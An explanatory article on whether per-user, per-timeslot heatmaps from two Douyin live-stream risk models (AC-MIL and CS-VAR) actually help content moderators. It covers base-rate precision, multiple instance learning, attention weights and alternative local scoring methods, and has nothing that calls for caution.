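# Heatmaps for risk scores: whether scores for single users and time slots help content moderators

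## What a risk score is and why moderators need to see its parts

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules and the law, and removing, hiding or stopping whatever breaks them. On large platforms, software scores nearly everything, and people review the small part it selects. Live streams are harder to moderate than finished videos because viewers are already watching when a violation happens, so a decision made an hour later protects few of them. TikTok suspended more than 42.8 million live sessions worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and restored over 3.75 million, according to Communicate Online's *TikTok removes 11.7 million violative videos across MENA in Q4 2025*.

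A room is a single live-streaming session, with its streamer, its viewers and everything they do in it. *Live or Lie* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a room on Douyin, the Chinese live-streaming platform, in which the streamer promotes handicraft jobs that people can do online and tells viewers to ask a "shopping assistant" for details. Soon afterwards, several planted accounts send virtual gifts and post comments claiming to have made money this way. Viewers who believe them later pay for training and materials, and the scammers vanish. The theft happens outside the room, so a moderator can find only the preparation inside it.

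Finding it takes time. In the Douyin data, a room's first 30 minutes hold about 700 recorded actions by about 36 users: comments, likes, gifts, shares and requests to join the stream, along with transcripts of the streamer's speech and text that software reads off the screen. These counts exclude users who only entered the room, and the researchers kept at most the 50 most active viewers. A moderator who read one action every two seconds would need about 23 minutes to read them all, and the plants' comments might be only a few lines.

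### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Platforms therefore screen rooms with a classifier first. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into classes, here "risky" and "normal". For each room it computes a risk score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the room is to break the rules. The platform picks a threshold, and the system flags every room that scores above it. Flagged rooms can go into a review queue, where moderators usually start with the highest scores.

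The quality of a threshold depends on recall, which is the share of risky rooms that the system flags, and on the false alarm rate, which is the share of normal rooms that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a platform has to choose between missing more risky rooms and flagging more normal ones. The social network Bluesky's moderation service, which combines automatic labelling with human oversight, flags cautiously. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that 83.7% of the flagged posts in one sample were harmful (the service's precision), but that in a random sample of posts the service had flagged only 22.2% of the harmful ones.

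At the threshold where the Douyin model in *Live or Lie* catches 90% of risky rooms, it also flags 12.6% of normal ones. That rate is tolerable in the test data, because the researchers kept all the risky rooms and sampled only ten normal rooms for each. Of every 1,100 test rooms, 100 are risky and 1,000 are normal. The model flags 90 of the risky rooms and 126 of the normal ones, so about 42% of the flagged rooms are risky.

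On a working platform risky rooms are much rarer than one in eleven. If π is their share among all rooms, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then the precision is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The second term in the denominator takes over as π shrinks. The table keeps the model's two rates fixed and changes only π.

| Share of rooms that are risky | Risky rooms caught, per 100,000 rooms | False alarms, per 100,000 rooms | Share of flagged rooms that are risky |
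|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 (the test data) | 8,182 | 11,455 | 42% |
| 0.29% (the share of hateful tweets on Twitter) | 261 | 12,563 | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | 90 | 12,587 | 0.7% |

At one risky room in a thousand, moderators would open about 140 normal rooms for every risky one.

The rate of one in a thousand is an assumption, but probably a reasonable one. The middle row comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), for which native speakers annotated 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. The paper estimated that 0.29% were hateful. For Douyin, we can make a rough guess from the *Live or Lie* test set, which covers two days in June 2025. One in eleven of its 22,462 rooms is risky, or about 1,000 a day. Douyin hosted more than 350,000 performing-arts streams a day in 2025, plus other kinds of streams, according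 to Huanqiu's *2026抖音直播行业生态大会召开,各方共议直播行业多元、繁荣发展* (2026). If the researchers drew on the whole platform, the share of known risky rooms was below 0.3%, but it could have been higher if they drew on a smaller pool.

The rarity of violations also makes accuracy figures hard to interpret. Douyin says its systems recognise violations with over 90% accuracy, according to Huanqiu's *抖音发布2025直播治理白皮书,违规曝光量减少37%* (2026). If accuracy here means the share of all verdicts that are correct, and one room in a thousand has a violation, a program that passed every room would be right 99.9% of the time.

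A platform can escape the problem by raising the threshold only if it lets more violations through. Tonneau and colleagues tested several hate-speech classifiers in eight languages and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. The classifiers did rank tweets well, with about half of the hateful tweets falling in the top 3.2% of scores, so it makes sense to review the highest scores first. Even then, most of the tweets reviewed would not be hateful. Out of 100,000 tweets, some 290 would be hateful, and about 145 of those would be among the 3,200 with the highest scores, so a reviewer would find one hateful tweet in every 22.

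The reviewer's job in such a queue is mostly to reject false alarms without missing the few real violations. Any aid has to help the reviewer tell the two apart. An aid that only made every flagged room look more suspicious would do harm far more often than good.

### Why only whole rooms have labels

The risk score doesn't show the reviewer where to look. Nobody has enough marked examples of risky moments to train a classifier to find them. *Deja Vu in Plots* (Qiao, Ao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a second Douyin model from largely the same team, explains that labels exist only for whole sessions because finer annotation costs too much. For the larger of the paper's two training sets, finer annotation would have to cover about 125 million actions, from 176,347 rooms with an average of 709 actions each.

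Multiple instance learning is training on groups of pieces when only the group has a label. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997) explained it with a locksmith example in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*. Every member of an office staff has a key that opens the supply room, but they hand over their whole key chains and refuse to point out the right key. The locksmith cannot try the door and must work out from the chains alone what shape a key needs to open it. The practical problem was drug design. A molecule can twist into many shapes, and a laboratory test shows whether the molecule binds to its target but not which shape binds.

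Their rule is simple: a group is positive if and only if at least one of its pieces is positive. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) call the group a "bag", and the name has stuck. If each piece k of a bag has a hidden label y_k, equal to 1 for positive and 0 for negative, then the label of a bag with K pieces is

Y = max(y_1, ..., y_K).

A positive label gives much less information about the pieces in a bag than a negative label, which means that every piece is negative. A positive label means only that at least one piece is positive, so for a bag of ten pieces, it rules out just one of the 1,024 possible ways to label them.

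Training has to narrow these down by comparing many bags, and it can settle on the wrong pieces without losing accuracy on the bags. Suppose every scam room in the training data contains both a false testimonial and a countdown timer, and normal rooms contain neither. A model that used only the timer would label every room correctly, but its scores for single pieces would be wrong, and the room labels could not reveal the mistake. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) cites earlier work in which such models had low accuracy on single pieces and different methods disagreed about the same pieces. The paper's own method gives each piece an attention weight, the share it receives when the model averages the pieces into one summary. According to the paper, high weights should ideally go to the "key instances", the pieces that trigger the label, but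 training does not force this to happen.

Live rooms are harder to label than the key chains. Qiao and colleagues point out in *Live or Lie* that single actions often appear harmless and that fraud emerges from their timing and from coordination between users. For example, a viewer who reports having earned money from home has broken no rule if the report is true, and viewers are supposed to send gifts. The original rule labels a room made up only of harmless pieces as normal, which is wrong for the handicraft scam. Both Douyin models relax the rule and let the pieces influence one another before scoring the room. This makes sense for detection, but it leaves unclear what the correct label for a single piece would be.

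### Patches, local scores and heatmaps

The Douyin work divides each room into parts by time and by user. Timeslots are equal intervals of a session, here 100 seconds each, so the first 30 minutes contain 18 timeslots. A patch is what one user does in one timeslot. (*Live or Lie* calls this a "capsule", and in medical imaging a patch is one tile of a tissue image.) With 36 users, an average room has at most 648 patches. Many are empty because activity comes in bursts. In one fraudulent phone sale, for example, a single viewer sent more than 20 likes within a short time.

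A local score is a number given to a patch or timeslot to show how much it matters to the risk score or how risky it is. These two quantities are different but easy to confuse, because both are usually shown as colours in a heatmap, a grid with users along one side and time along the other. In *Live or Lie* the colours show attention weights, while in *Deja Vu in Plots* they show risk estimates from a separate part of the model.

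The heatmap of the handicraft room in *Live or Lie* is brightest for groups of viewers who were active just when the streamer was promoting the jobs. A moderator could open those patches first and recognize the scheme after reading perhaps a dozen comments. Qiao and colleagues describe such highlights as actionable evidence for intervention, but whether they qualify as such evidence depends on three separate properties.

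### Faithful, accurate, useful

Faithfulness is how well the local scores match what the model used to reach its risk score, so a faithful heatmap of a bad model will show bad reasons. Localisation accuracy is how well the high local scores coincide with the parts of the room that people have marked as violations, regardless of how the model works. Usefulness is whether seeing the heatmap helps reviewers decide correctly more often, or equally well in less time. Researchers can test faithfulness by deleting patches and checking how the risk score changes, and localisation accuracy by comparing the heatmap with human markings, but only an experiment with people can establish usefulness.

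A heatmap can be faithful and still miss the violation. Hate-speech filters, for example, tend to react to swearing. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of Twitch's AutoMod chat filter, reports that nearly 73% of the filter's false alarms on one collection of test sentences contained profanity. That collection is full of swear words, which inflates the figure, but Tonneau and colleagues found a similar pattern in tweets, where merely offensive posts, with no attack on a protected group, made up 38% of the top 0.5% of scores. Neither study drew heatmaps, but if a model flagged a comment because of a swear word, a faithful heatmap would highlight that word, which isn't a violation. The heatmap might still help a reviewer see quickly that the alarm was false.

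Conversely, a heatmap can mark the violation but misrepresent how the model reached its risk score. This could happen with the design in *Deja Vu in Plots*, because one part of the model computes the room's risk score and another part, which learns to imitate the judgements of a large language model, produces the local scores. The local scores could correctly mark a fake testimonial even if the risk score rested mainly on a burst of likes. Qiao and colleagues do not test whether this happens. If it does, a moderator who cited the testimonial as the reason for the alarm would have found a real violation but misunderstood what triggered the alarm, and would not know that a popular, honest streamer could trigger it too.

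A heatmap can faithfully show what drove the model's score, and mark the right places, without helping the moderator. *Live or Lie* includes a room that promoted illegal gambling. The streamer showed live football scores and dropped hints, some viewers asked where to bet, and planted accounts told them where to find the link. The model gave high attention to the streamer's hints and the viewers' responses. If that attention was faithful and the promotion did take place in the marked patches, the heatmap would help a moderator decide whether to stop the stream. It could be worse than having no heatmap for deciding which accounts to suspend, because most of the suspicious participants appeared to be real users being lured in, and high attention does not distinguish them from the planted accounts. A less accurate heatmap may be more useful. One that highlighted the time slot just before the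 violation would match human markings poorly but still bring the reviewer within a couple of minutes of it.

The false alarms make usefulness the hardest of these properties to secure. Attention weights in a room always add up to 1, so a normal room has its brightest patches too. A moderator who opens one of the 140 normal rooms will see highlighted comments and may take them as evidence of a violation. Accepting the model's prediction when it is wrong is called over-reliance. A heatmap could reduce it by exposing a poor reason for the alarm, or increase it by making the alarm look well founded. *Live or Lie* and *Deja Vu in Plots* cannot show which happens, because neither includes an experiment with moderators. Their evaluations measure how well the models sort rooms and illustrate the heatmaps with selected cases of real violations.

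## How two Douyin models score each user and timeslot

*Live or Lie* presents AC-MIL (action-aware capsule multiple instance learning), and *Deja Vu in Plots* presents CS-VAR (cross-session evidence-aware retrieval-augmented detector). Both models take the same kind of log as input and divide it into the same patches. They differ in how they compute a risk score from the patches, and even more in what determines the heatmap's colours.

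### Why patches

A platform needs to point to the segments that justify suspending a room, and Qiao and colleagues list this in *Live or Lie* among the requirements for a detection system. A single action is usually too small to justify a suspension. In the fraudulent phone sale, a patch keeps the viewer's burst of likes together, which makes it recognisable as an attempt to inflate the room's popularity. The rows of the grid are also useful because each one is an account that may have taken part in a fraud, whereas a row in most time-series data is a variable such as temperature.

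Qiao and colleagues also observed in *Deja Vu in Plots* that rooms advertising part-time jobs and rooms selling cheap phones can go through nearly the same steps, from the first promotion to hurrying the audience. Because the rooms differ on the surface, the resemblance is easier to find by comparing short segments than by comparing whole rooms.

These are good reasons to organise a log by patches, and a moderator could read most patches in seconds. But a single patch is poorly suited to showing coordination. If two accounts post nearly identical testimonials, the resemblance is suspicious, but it can't be seen in either patch alone. Both models therefore pass information between patches, which makes the score for any one patch harder to interpret.

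The grid has 18 columns and at most 51 rows, one for the streamer and one for each of up to 50 viewers, so it has up to 918 patches. A room with a full grid and the average 700 actions would have at least 218 empty patches, and neither paper explains whether an empty patch gets a local score.

Some evidence never enters the grid, so heatmaps can't show it. The grid includes only the 50 viewers with the most actions, so it may leave out a planted account that posts one well-timed testimonial in a busy room. The platform samples the streamer's speech and on-screen text at scheduled inspections, so a gap in the streamer's row could mean that the platform took no sample, rather than that the streamer was silent.

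The length of a timeslot is also somewhat arbitrary. AC-MIL sorted rooms about equally well with timeslots of 50, 100 and 150 seconds, which would give the same room's heatmap 36, 18 or 12 columns. Accuracy on whole rooms is therefore no reason to prefer one of these heatmaps to another.

### How AC-MIL turns actions into patches

AC-MIL represents each action by four items, (u, t, a, x): the user, the time, the type of action and any text that goes with it. A language model for Chinese has already turned the text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. AC-MIL shortens this vector and joins it to another vector, which it learns for the type of action:

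e = [vector for a, shortened vector for x].

The formula leaves out u and t. At this stage the user has no effect, and the time only determines the order of the actions.

The model then runs a Transformer over all the actions in the room. A Transformer is a neural network that replaces each item's vector with a mixture of all the items' vectors, in proportions set by attention weights. AC-MIL also adds an artificial item, called a summary token, to the front of the sequence. The token's vector collects information from the whole room and becomes the first of the room summaries that the model later combines.

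After this step, a comment's vector also reflects information from outside that comment. If three accounts post similar testimonials, each testimonial's vector can include information about the other two and about what the streamer was promoting at the time.

Only now does AC-MIL sort the actions into patches. For each patch it runs an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. The final state of the memory becomes the patch vector:

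c(u,k) = last state of the LSTM over the actions of user u in timeslot k.

The model applies the Transformer before it builds the patches, so a patch can receive a high local score because of something another user did. If the model had built the patches first, each patch vector would have summarised one user's behaviour in isolation. A moderator who opened a high-scoring patch might find a harmless comment and no clue to why the model gave the patch so much weight.

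### How AC-MIL relates patches to each other

AC-MIL next builds a graph in which every patch is a point and the connections have different strengths. It distinguishes four relations between patches.

| Relation | When it holds | A pattern it could help to find |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The timeslots are the same or adjacent | Several accounts praising a product at once |
| User | Both patches belong to the same user | A viewer who moves from questions to recommendations |
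| Streamer and viewer | One patch belongs to the streamer and the other to a viewer | Planted replies to a sales pitch |
| Remainder | None of the other relations holds | Two accounts that repeat a script 20 minutes apart |

For patches i and j, the model computes a similarity s(i,j) from the dot product of their vectors. It also learns a weight γ for each relation. The strength of the connection is

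Ã(i,j) = s(i,j) × (sum of γ over the relations that hold between i and j).

Two patches can be related in more than one way. For example, a streamer's patch and a viewer's patch in the next timeslot are connected by both time and role, so both weights count. A softmax function then converts the strengths in each row of the matrix Ã into positive numbers that add up to 1, which form a row of a new matrix A.

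A second Transformer, this time over patches, uses A to adjust its attention. For each patch it computes a query and a key, two vectors that it derives from the patch vector with learned rules. The dot product of one patch's query and another's key determines how much attention the first pays to the second. With the queries in a matrix Q, the keys in K and vectors of length d, the attention weights are

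softmax((QKᵀ + A) / √d).

The model multiplies these weights by a further set of vectors, the values, and adds up the results to obtain refined patch vectors.

The direct effect of the graph in this formula is small. Every entry of A lies between 0 and 1, so the graph can raise one patch's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most e^(1/√d). With the paper's vectors of 128 numbers, that is an increase of about 9%. The Transformer has eight attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation, each with its own learned rules. If each head works with 16 of the 128 numbers, as is usual, the limit is 28%. Typical effects would be much smaller, since the entries in each row of A add up to 1 across hundreds of patches.

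### Four room summaries and one risk score

The second Transformer has its own summary token, which produces a patch-level summary of the room. Two more branches then take the refined patch vectors as input.

The user branch runs a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, over each user's patches in chronological order to produce one vector per user. It then averages these vectors using attention weights, with a learned bonus for the streamer because the streamer is central to the room.

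The timeslot branch averages the patches within each timeslot, again with attention weights, and runs a GRU over the resulting 18 vectors. The GRU's final state can reflect a build-up of suspicious activity over half an hour.

The room now has four summaries: h_a from the actions, h_c from the patches, h_u from the users and h_t from the timeslots. AC-MIL computes a gate g for each summary, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the summary itself, and adds them up:

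h = g_a h_a + g_c h_c + g_u h_u + g_t h_t.

A small neural network turns h into the risk score. Training compares the score with the room's label and adjusts the whole model to reduce the error. The training objective does not include the local scores.

### What the AC-MIL heatmap leaves out

The heatmap shows how the summary token in the second Transformer distributes its attention over the patches. If q is the token's query, k_j the key of patch j, and b_j the strength of the connection between the token and that patch, the local score is

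α_j = exp((q·k_j + b_j) / √d) / Σ_m exp((q·k_m + b_m) / √d),

where the sum runs over the patches. A setting that the researchers tuned between 1 and 2 controls the strength b. If it is the same for every patch, it cancels out of the comparison between patches.

Qiao and colleagues describe α_j as the contribution of patch j to the room's representation, but it doesn't measure how much the patch raises or lowers the risk score. The model multiplies α_j by the patch's value vector, which can move the score in either direction. A patch of ordinary chat could therefore be bright on the heatmap because it lowered the room's risk score.

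The larger omission is that α belongs to only one of the four summaries, h_c. If the four summaries are of similar size and a room's gates are 0.1 for h_c and 0.9 for h_t, the risk score depends mainly on the timeslot branch. The heatmap would look the same if those gates were reversed. The paper does not report the gate values.

An ablation study, which compares a model with versions that lack some component, gives a rough idea of how much each branch matters. The full AC-MIL reached a PR-AUC of 0.731 on the June data. PR-AUC measures how well a model ranks risky rooms above normal ones, with a maximum of 1. The score was 0.719 without h_c and the graph, and 0.716 without the timeslot branch. Because these versions are different models, their scores can't establish how much the full AC-MIL relies on each branch, but they do show that a model of this kind can score rooms nearly as well without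 the branch that the heatmap displays.

The other branches also have attention weights. The timeslot branch weights each patch within its timeslot, and the user branch weights each user within the room. Training does not require these weights to agree with α. A viewer could be dark in the heatmap and still have the largest weight in the user branch, and a moderator would have no way to notice.

The graph of relations is also missing, which is surprising because the paper presents it as the means of uncovering coordinated behaviour. The second Transformer has just one layer, so the summary token draws on the patch vectors as they were before they exchanged information through the graph. The token belongs to no user or timeslot, so none of the four relations applies to it. Unless the code differs from the printed equations, the graph therefore affects the refined patch vectors, which go to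 the user and timeslot branches, but not α or h_c.

If the bright patches in the handicraft room reflect coordination between the streamer and the planted accounts, AC-MIL must have detected it earlier, when the first Transformer mixed the actions of all users. That is possible, but it creates a different problem for the moderator, because the heatmap assigns the weight to the patch where the information ended up, and the information may have come from elsewhere in the room. For example, a testimonial could be bright because of something the streamer said a minute earlier, while the patch containing the streamer's words is dark.

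The equation for α also has no index for the eight heads, and the paper does not explain how to combine them. If one patch received 40% of the attention in one head and none in the others, while a second patch received 6% in every head, averaging the heads would make the second patch slightly brighter, at 6% against 5%. Taking the maximum would instead make the first patch far brighter, at 40% against 6%.

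It is also unclear what happens to the summary token's attention to itself. If 90% of its attention went to itself and the patches shared the rest, a heatmap rescaled to add up to 1 would look as vivid as one in which the patches received all of it.

### How CS-VAR learns from a language model

CS-VAR pairs a small model, PatchNet, with a large language model used only in training. PatchNet has the same first stages as AC-MIL: a Transformer over all actions, an LSTM for each patch, and a one-layer Transformer over patches with the four relations. It has no user or timeslot branch and no gates. A small network, the session head, computes the risk score directly from the summary token's vector.

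The researchers first train PatchNet on room labels alone and stop when its performance on validation data begins to decline. For each room, they then give the language model the five streamer patches and the three viewer patches with the highest PatchNet attention weights.

The split is uneven because, according to Qiao and colleagues, the streamer drives the story, whereas viewers' behaviour is fragmented and noisy. The drawback is that a room with ten planted accounts can supply patches from at most three of them.

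The next step is to build a searchable collection of patches from many rooms, all of which PatchNet has classed as risky. The language model reads the chosen patches of one room together, so that it can interpret a remark such as "ask the assistant" in context, and writes a short summary of each patch. The collection stores each summary with the patch's vector from PatchNet.

For each chosen patch in a training room, the system then finds the most similar patch from a different room, measuring similarity by the angle between their vectors. The language model receives at most eight patches and a summary of each one's match.

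The language model, Doubao 1.5 Pro, gives each patch a risk score and a saliency weight, which expresses how much the patch matters to the overall risk. It also gives the room a risk score. All of these numbers are between 0 and 1. The prompt instructs the model to act as a risk control expert with ten years of experience, to judge each patch independently first, and to treat the match from another room as a secondary reference. It also lists warning signs, including coded language for gambling, artificial urgency, and words such as "benefits" and "discounts" that can disguise a scam.

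PatchNet then learns to reproduce these judgements. It gains a second small network, the patch head, which computes a risk score ŷ_k for each patch k. The training minimises a loss with three parts:

L = L_s + β L_p + δ L_p2s.

L_s measures the session head's error against the room's true label, as in the initial training. L_p is the mean squared difference between the patch head's scores and the language model's scores for the chosen patches. L_p2s is the squared difference between the saliency-weighted average of the patch head's scores and the language model's score for the room. The constants β and δ weight the two added terms, and the researchers tried values from 0.5 to 2 for each.

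The two added parts can conflict. Suppose that the language model gives one patch a risk of 0.7 and a saliency of 0.8, gives another a risk of 0.1 and a saliency of 0.3, and gives the room a risk of 0.75. If PatchNet copied the patch scores perfectly, their weighted average would be

(0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.54,

which is well below 0.75. With β and δ both equal to 1, the scores that minimise the sum of L_p and L_p2s are about 0.84 and 0.15. The training would thus push both patches above the language model's own estimates.

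Such a gap is likely when the pieces of a room look fairly harmless but the combination does not, as in the coordinated scams that the model is meant to catch. The scores of single patches then include some of the risk that comes from the combination. A moderator may think a score of 0.84 describes only what one person did in 100 seconds, when part of it comes from what others did.

After training, PatchNet runs without searching the collection or calling the language model, which would be too slow and expensive for thousands of simultaneous rooms.

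### What the CS-VAR heatmap leaves out

The colours in the CS-VAR heatmap show the patch head's scores ŷ_k. The session head does not use these scores, so deleting the patch head from the finished model would not change any room's risk score. AC-MIL's attention weights, by contrast, are part of the calculation that produces its risk score.

No part of the loss compares the patch head's output with the session head's, so a room could have a risk score of 0.95 and a heatmap with no patch above 0.2, or a low risk score and several high-scoring patches. The two heads share the layers beneath them, though, so the same things in a room may often affect both outputs. Training on the language model's judgements also raised the risk score's PR-AUC on the May data from 0.759 to 0.772, which suggests that what PatchNet learned about patches helped it to score rooms.

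PatchNet also computes attention weights, which would make a more direct heatmap. The summary token is the only input to the session head, so these weights cover the only route from the patches to the risk score. That makes them more complete than the weights in AC-MIL's heatmap, although they also don't show whether a patch raises or lowers the score. CS-VAR uses PatchNet's weights to choose patches for the language model, but the published heatmap shows the patch head's scores.

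The patch head scores each patch from 0 to 1, so the heatmap for a room in which nothing happened can be dark throughout, whereas attention makes some patches stand out even in a normal room. A score of 0.8 can also mean the same thing in two rooms, unlike an attention weight. A heatmap that can be dark is potentially much more useful to a moderator whose queue consists mostly of false alarms.

Whether the heatmap will be dark for normal rooms depends on the language model, because the true labels do not enter L_p or L_p2s. Two parts of the setup could bias the model toward suspicion. The collection contains only patches from rooms that PatchNet flagged as suspicious, so even a harmless comment is always paired with its closest match from a suspected room. The prompt also includes the claim that malicious actors rarely expose themselves. The instruction to judge each patch independently may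 counteract this bias, and the model can return a verdict of "normal". The paper does not report how the model scored patches from normal rooms.

The language model also judges very few patches. In a room with 36 users and activity in every cell, eight patches would be about 1% of the grid. Across the May training set, the patch head can learn from as many as 1.4 million judgements, but all of them are of patches that already had high attention weights. The heatmap applies the patch head to the whole grid, including kinds of patches that were rare or absent in training. Its scores for a single like or a routine greeting are extrapolations, and they could be wrong without affecting any part of the loss.

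Much of what the language model used is also missing from what the moderator sees. When the language model compares a testimonial with a similar one from an earlier scam, a moderator could check that scam as evidence. PatchNet performs no search at inference, so it cannot identify the room that the testimonial resembles. The prompts also ask for written explanations, but the loss uses only the numbers, so the moderator sees a colour that imitates the language model's judgement with no explanation.

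As with AC-MIL, the paper does not fully specify the calculation. It does not state whether the patch head reads the patch vectors before or after the second Transformer refines them. If the head reads the refined vectors, the graph of relations influences the heatmap, and each local score includes information from other patches, passed through the graph. If it reads the earlier vectors, information from other users enters each score only through the first Transformer.

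### The missing removal test

Neither paper tests whether deleting the brightest patches lowers the risk score more than deleting random ones. The ablation studies in both papers remove parts of the model and measure its accuracy over thousands of rooms, so they cannot show whether the bright patches in a given room affected its score.

Such a removal test is hard to design for a live room. *Outsmarting the Chameleon* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same team, argues that it is difficult to change a room's raw input without making it incoherent. If we delete a streamer's sales pitch, for example, the viewers' replies remain, and the result is unlike any room in the training data. This is a reason to interpret a removal test cautiously, but the difficulty of testing the heatmaps doesn't make them more trustworthy.

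The same paper describes models such as AC-MIL as "largely associative", meaning that their predictions depend on the stories scammers use to disguise their aims. Scammers can present the same attempt to lure viewers off the platform as a lottery, a job offer or an investment tip. If a model had learned to recognise the job offer, a faithful heatmap would highlight it, but the job offer is the part that scammers can most easily replace.

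The remedy proposed by Qiao and colleagues adds a module between the patches and the risk score. The module splits AC-MIL's room vector into one part for the intent and another for the packaging, rescales the packaging part according to its typical size in recently processed rooms, and computes the score from both parts. A room's score therefore depends partly on which other rooms the system has just processed, which a heatmap of a single room cannot show.

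Outside researchers can examine AC-MIL because the team has released the code and a masked version of the data. The card for the public dataset, yrqiao's *Live Streaming Room Risk Assessment (May/June 2025)*, describes the interpretability of single patches as "model-derived" and warns against treating predictions as final enforcement decisions without human review. The masking removes some details of users' behaviour and lowers AC-MIL's PR-AUC on the May data from 0.768 to 0.652. A removal test on the public data would therefore examine a weaker model than the one in the paper, and that model's heatmaps might highlight different patches.

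## Other ways to compute local scores, and why they disagree

AC-MIL's attention weights and CS-VAR's patch scores are two of many ways to colour a heatmap. Most of the others come from medical imaging, where a model gives one diagnosis for a tissue slide cut into thousands of patches. These methods can produce quite different heatmaps for the same item and the same model, mainly because each measures a different aspect of a patch's role.

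A toy room with three patches makes the differences easy to calculate. The streamer pitches a job, a planted account posts a testimonial, and a viewer posts a harmless greeting. The model gives each patch an attention weight and a logit. A logit is a score before its conversion to the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)).

A logit of 0 corresponds to a score of 0.5, and positive logits point towards "risky".

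| Patch | Attention weight a | Patch logit s |
|---|---|---|
| Streamer's pitch | 0.2 | +3 |
| Planted testimonial | 0.3 | +2 |
| Harmless greeting | 0.5 | −1 |

The room logit is the average of the patch logits, weighted by attention:

0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.7,

which gives a risk score of 0.67. An attention heatmap would show the greeting as the brightest patch. If we delete the greeting and let the other two patches share the attention in the same proportions, the room logit rises to 2.4 and the risk score to 0.92. The brightest patch was holding the score down. A moderator who opened it first would find nothing wrong and might dismiss a correct alarm.

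### Four ways to pool patches

Pooling combines many patches into one verdict. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) compares four pooling rules on data such as heart recordings. In the table, z_j is the vector for patch j, a_j is its attention weight, K is the number of patches, and g is the classifier that turns a vector into a logit.

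| Pooling rule | Room logit | Local score | Signed and class-specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging patch predictions | (1/K) Σ g(z_j) | g(z_j) | Yes |
| Attention | g(Σ a_j z_j) | a_j | No |
| Additive | Σ g(a_j z_j) | g(a_j z_j) | Yes |
| Conjunctive | Σ a_j g(z_j) | a_j g(z_j) | Yes |

(The paper lets each attention value lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and divides the sums by K, which changes the scale of the scores.)

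Three of the rules thus produce signed scores as a by-product of the risk score. These scores are also class-specific, so a classifier with several outputs, such as "gambling" and "job scam", gives each patch a separate score for each output. A remark about betting odds could count for gambling and against a job scam, whereas attention would give it a single number for both.

Averaging is the simplest rule but works badly when violations are rare within a room. If one of 648 patches has a logit of +10 and the rest have −1, the average is −0.98 and the room looks normal. Ilse and colleagues therefore consider the mean a poor way to combine patch scores. Their attention pooling replaces the equal shares with learned ones:

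a_j = exp(w · tanh(V z_j)) / Σ_m exp(w · tanh(V z_m)),

where training sets the numbers in w and V. The exponent rates each patch separately, and the division turns the ratings into shares. This is why the remaining patches in the toy room keep their proportions when one disappears.

The toy room has a linear classifier with no constant term, so attention, additive and conjunctive pooling all give it a logit of 0.7. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) show in *CAR-MIL* that the room logit in this case is exactly the sum of the products a_j s_j. These products are the patches' contributions: +0.6 for the pitch, +0.6 for the testimonial and −0.5 for the greeting.

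With a non-linear classifier, the rules give different results. Suppose two testimonials each have a strength of 3 and an attention weight of 0.3, and the rest of the room has a strength of 0. The classifier returns 0 for any strength below 1 and otherwise returns the amount above 1. Attention pooling adds up the weighted strengths first, gets 1.8, and returns a logit of 0.8. Additive pooling classifies each weighted testimonial separately, and since each has a weighted strength of only 0.9, it returns 0. Conjunctive pooling classifies the full strengths first, then applies the weights, and returns 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2.

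Attention pooling produces the 0.8 only because the two testimonials appear together, so neither has an obvious share of it. Additive pooling rules out such effects at the pooling step and, according to *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022), allows an exact calculation of each region's contribution. But it may be less accurate on tasks where combinations matter, such as detecting coordinated fraud.

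Even an exact contribution is calculated for a patch vector, which can contain more than what that user did. With additive pooling, AC-MIL's contributions would add up exactly, but a testimonial's contribution could still include the influence of the streamer's words, because the first Transformer mixes information between users.

### Scoring a patch alone or leaving it out

Other methods work on a trained model without changing its design. Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, say that such a method should show both which patches matter and what outcome each of them supports. Attention shows at most which patches matter. The paper's simplest methods only require that the model can be run on part of an item.

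One way to compute local scores is to run the model on each patch alone. In the toy room, a lone patch receives all the attention, so the scores are 0.95 for the pitch, 0.88 for the testimonial and 0.27 for the greeting. These scores are never negative, so they do not directly show evidence against a violation, although the greeting's low score suggests some.

A patch may also mean something different on its own, as a testimonial does without the sales pitch around it. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, describe an extreme case from a model that predicts infection with human papillomavirus from slides of head and neck tumours. The model gave one slide a score close to 0, but gave every patch of that slide a score between 0.95 and 0.97 when it scored the patches alone. A heatmap of those patch scores would suggest strong evidence of infection across a slide that the model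 had scored as negative.

Part of the trouble may be that a single patch is very different from the training data. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that deleting patches is safe because these models accept inputs of any size, but a model can accept a small input and still give a wrong answer. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Symb-xMIL*, trained a model on groups of exactly 30 handwritten digits and found that its accuracy fell to as low as 15% on small groups. Training on groups of 1 to 30 digits kept it above 92%. Douyin's models learn from rooms with hundreds of actions, so it would be unwise to trust their scores for a single patch without first testing the models on small inputs.

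The opposite approach is to leave out one patch at a time and record how much the score falls. In the toy room, the score falls by 0.14 without the pitch and by 0.13 without the testimonial, and rises by 0.25 without the greeting. Comparing logits is often better, because scores near 1 barely change. If leaving out a patch lowers a room's logit from 6 to 4, the score falls only from 0.998 to 0.982.

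For attention pooling with a linear classifier, the leave-one-out value in logits has a simple form. If F is the room logit, deleting patch j lowers it by

a_j (s_j − F) / (1 − a_j).

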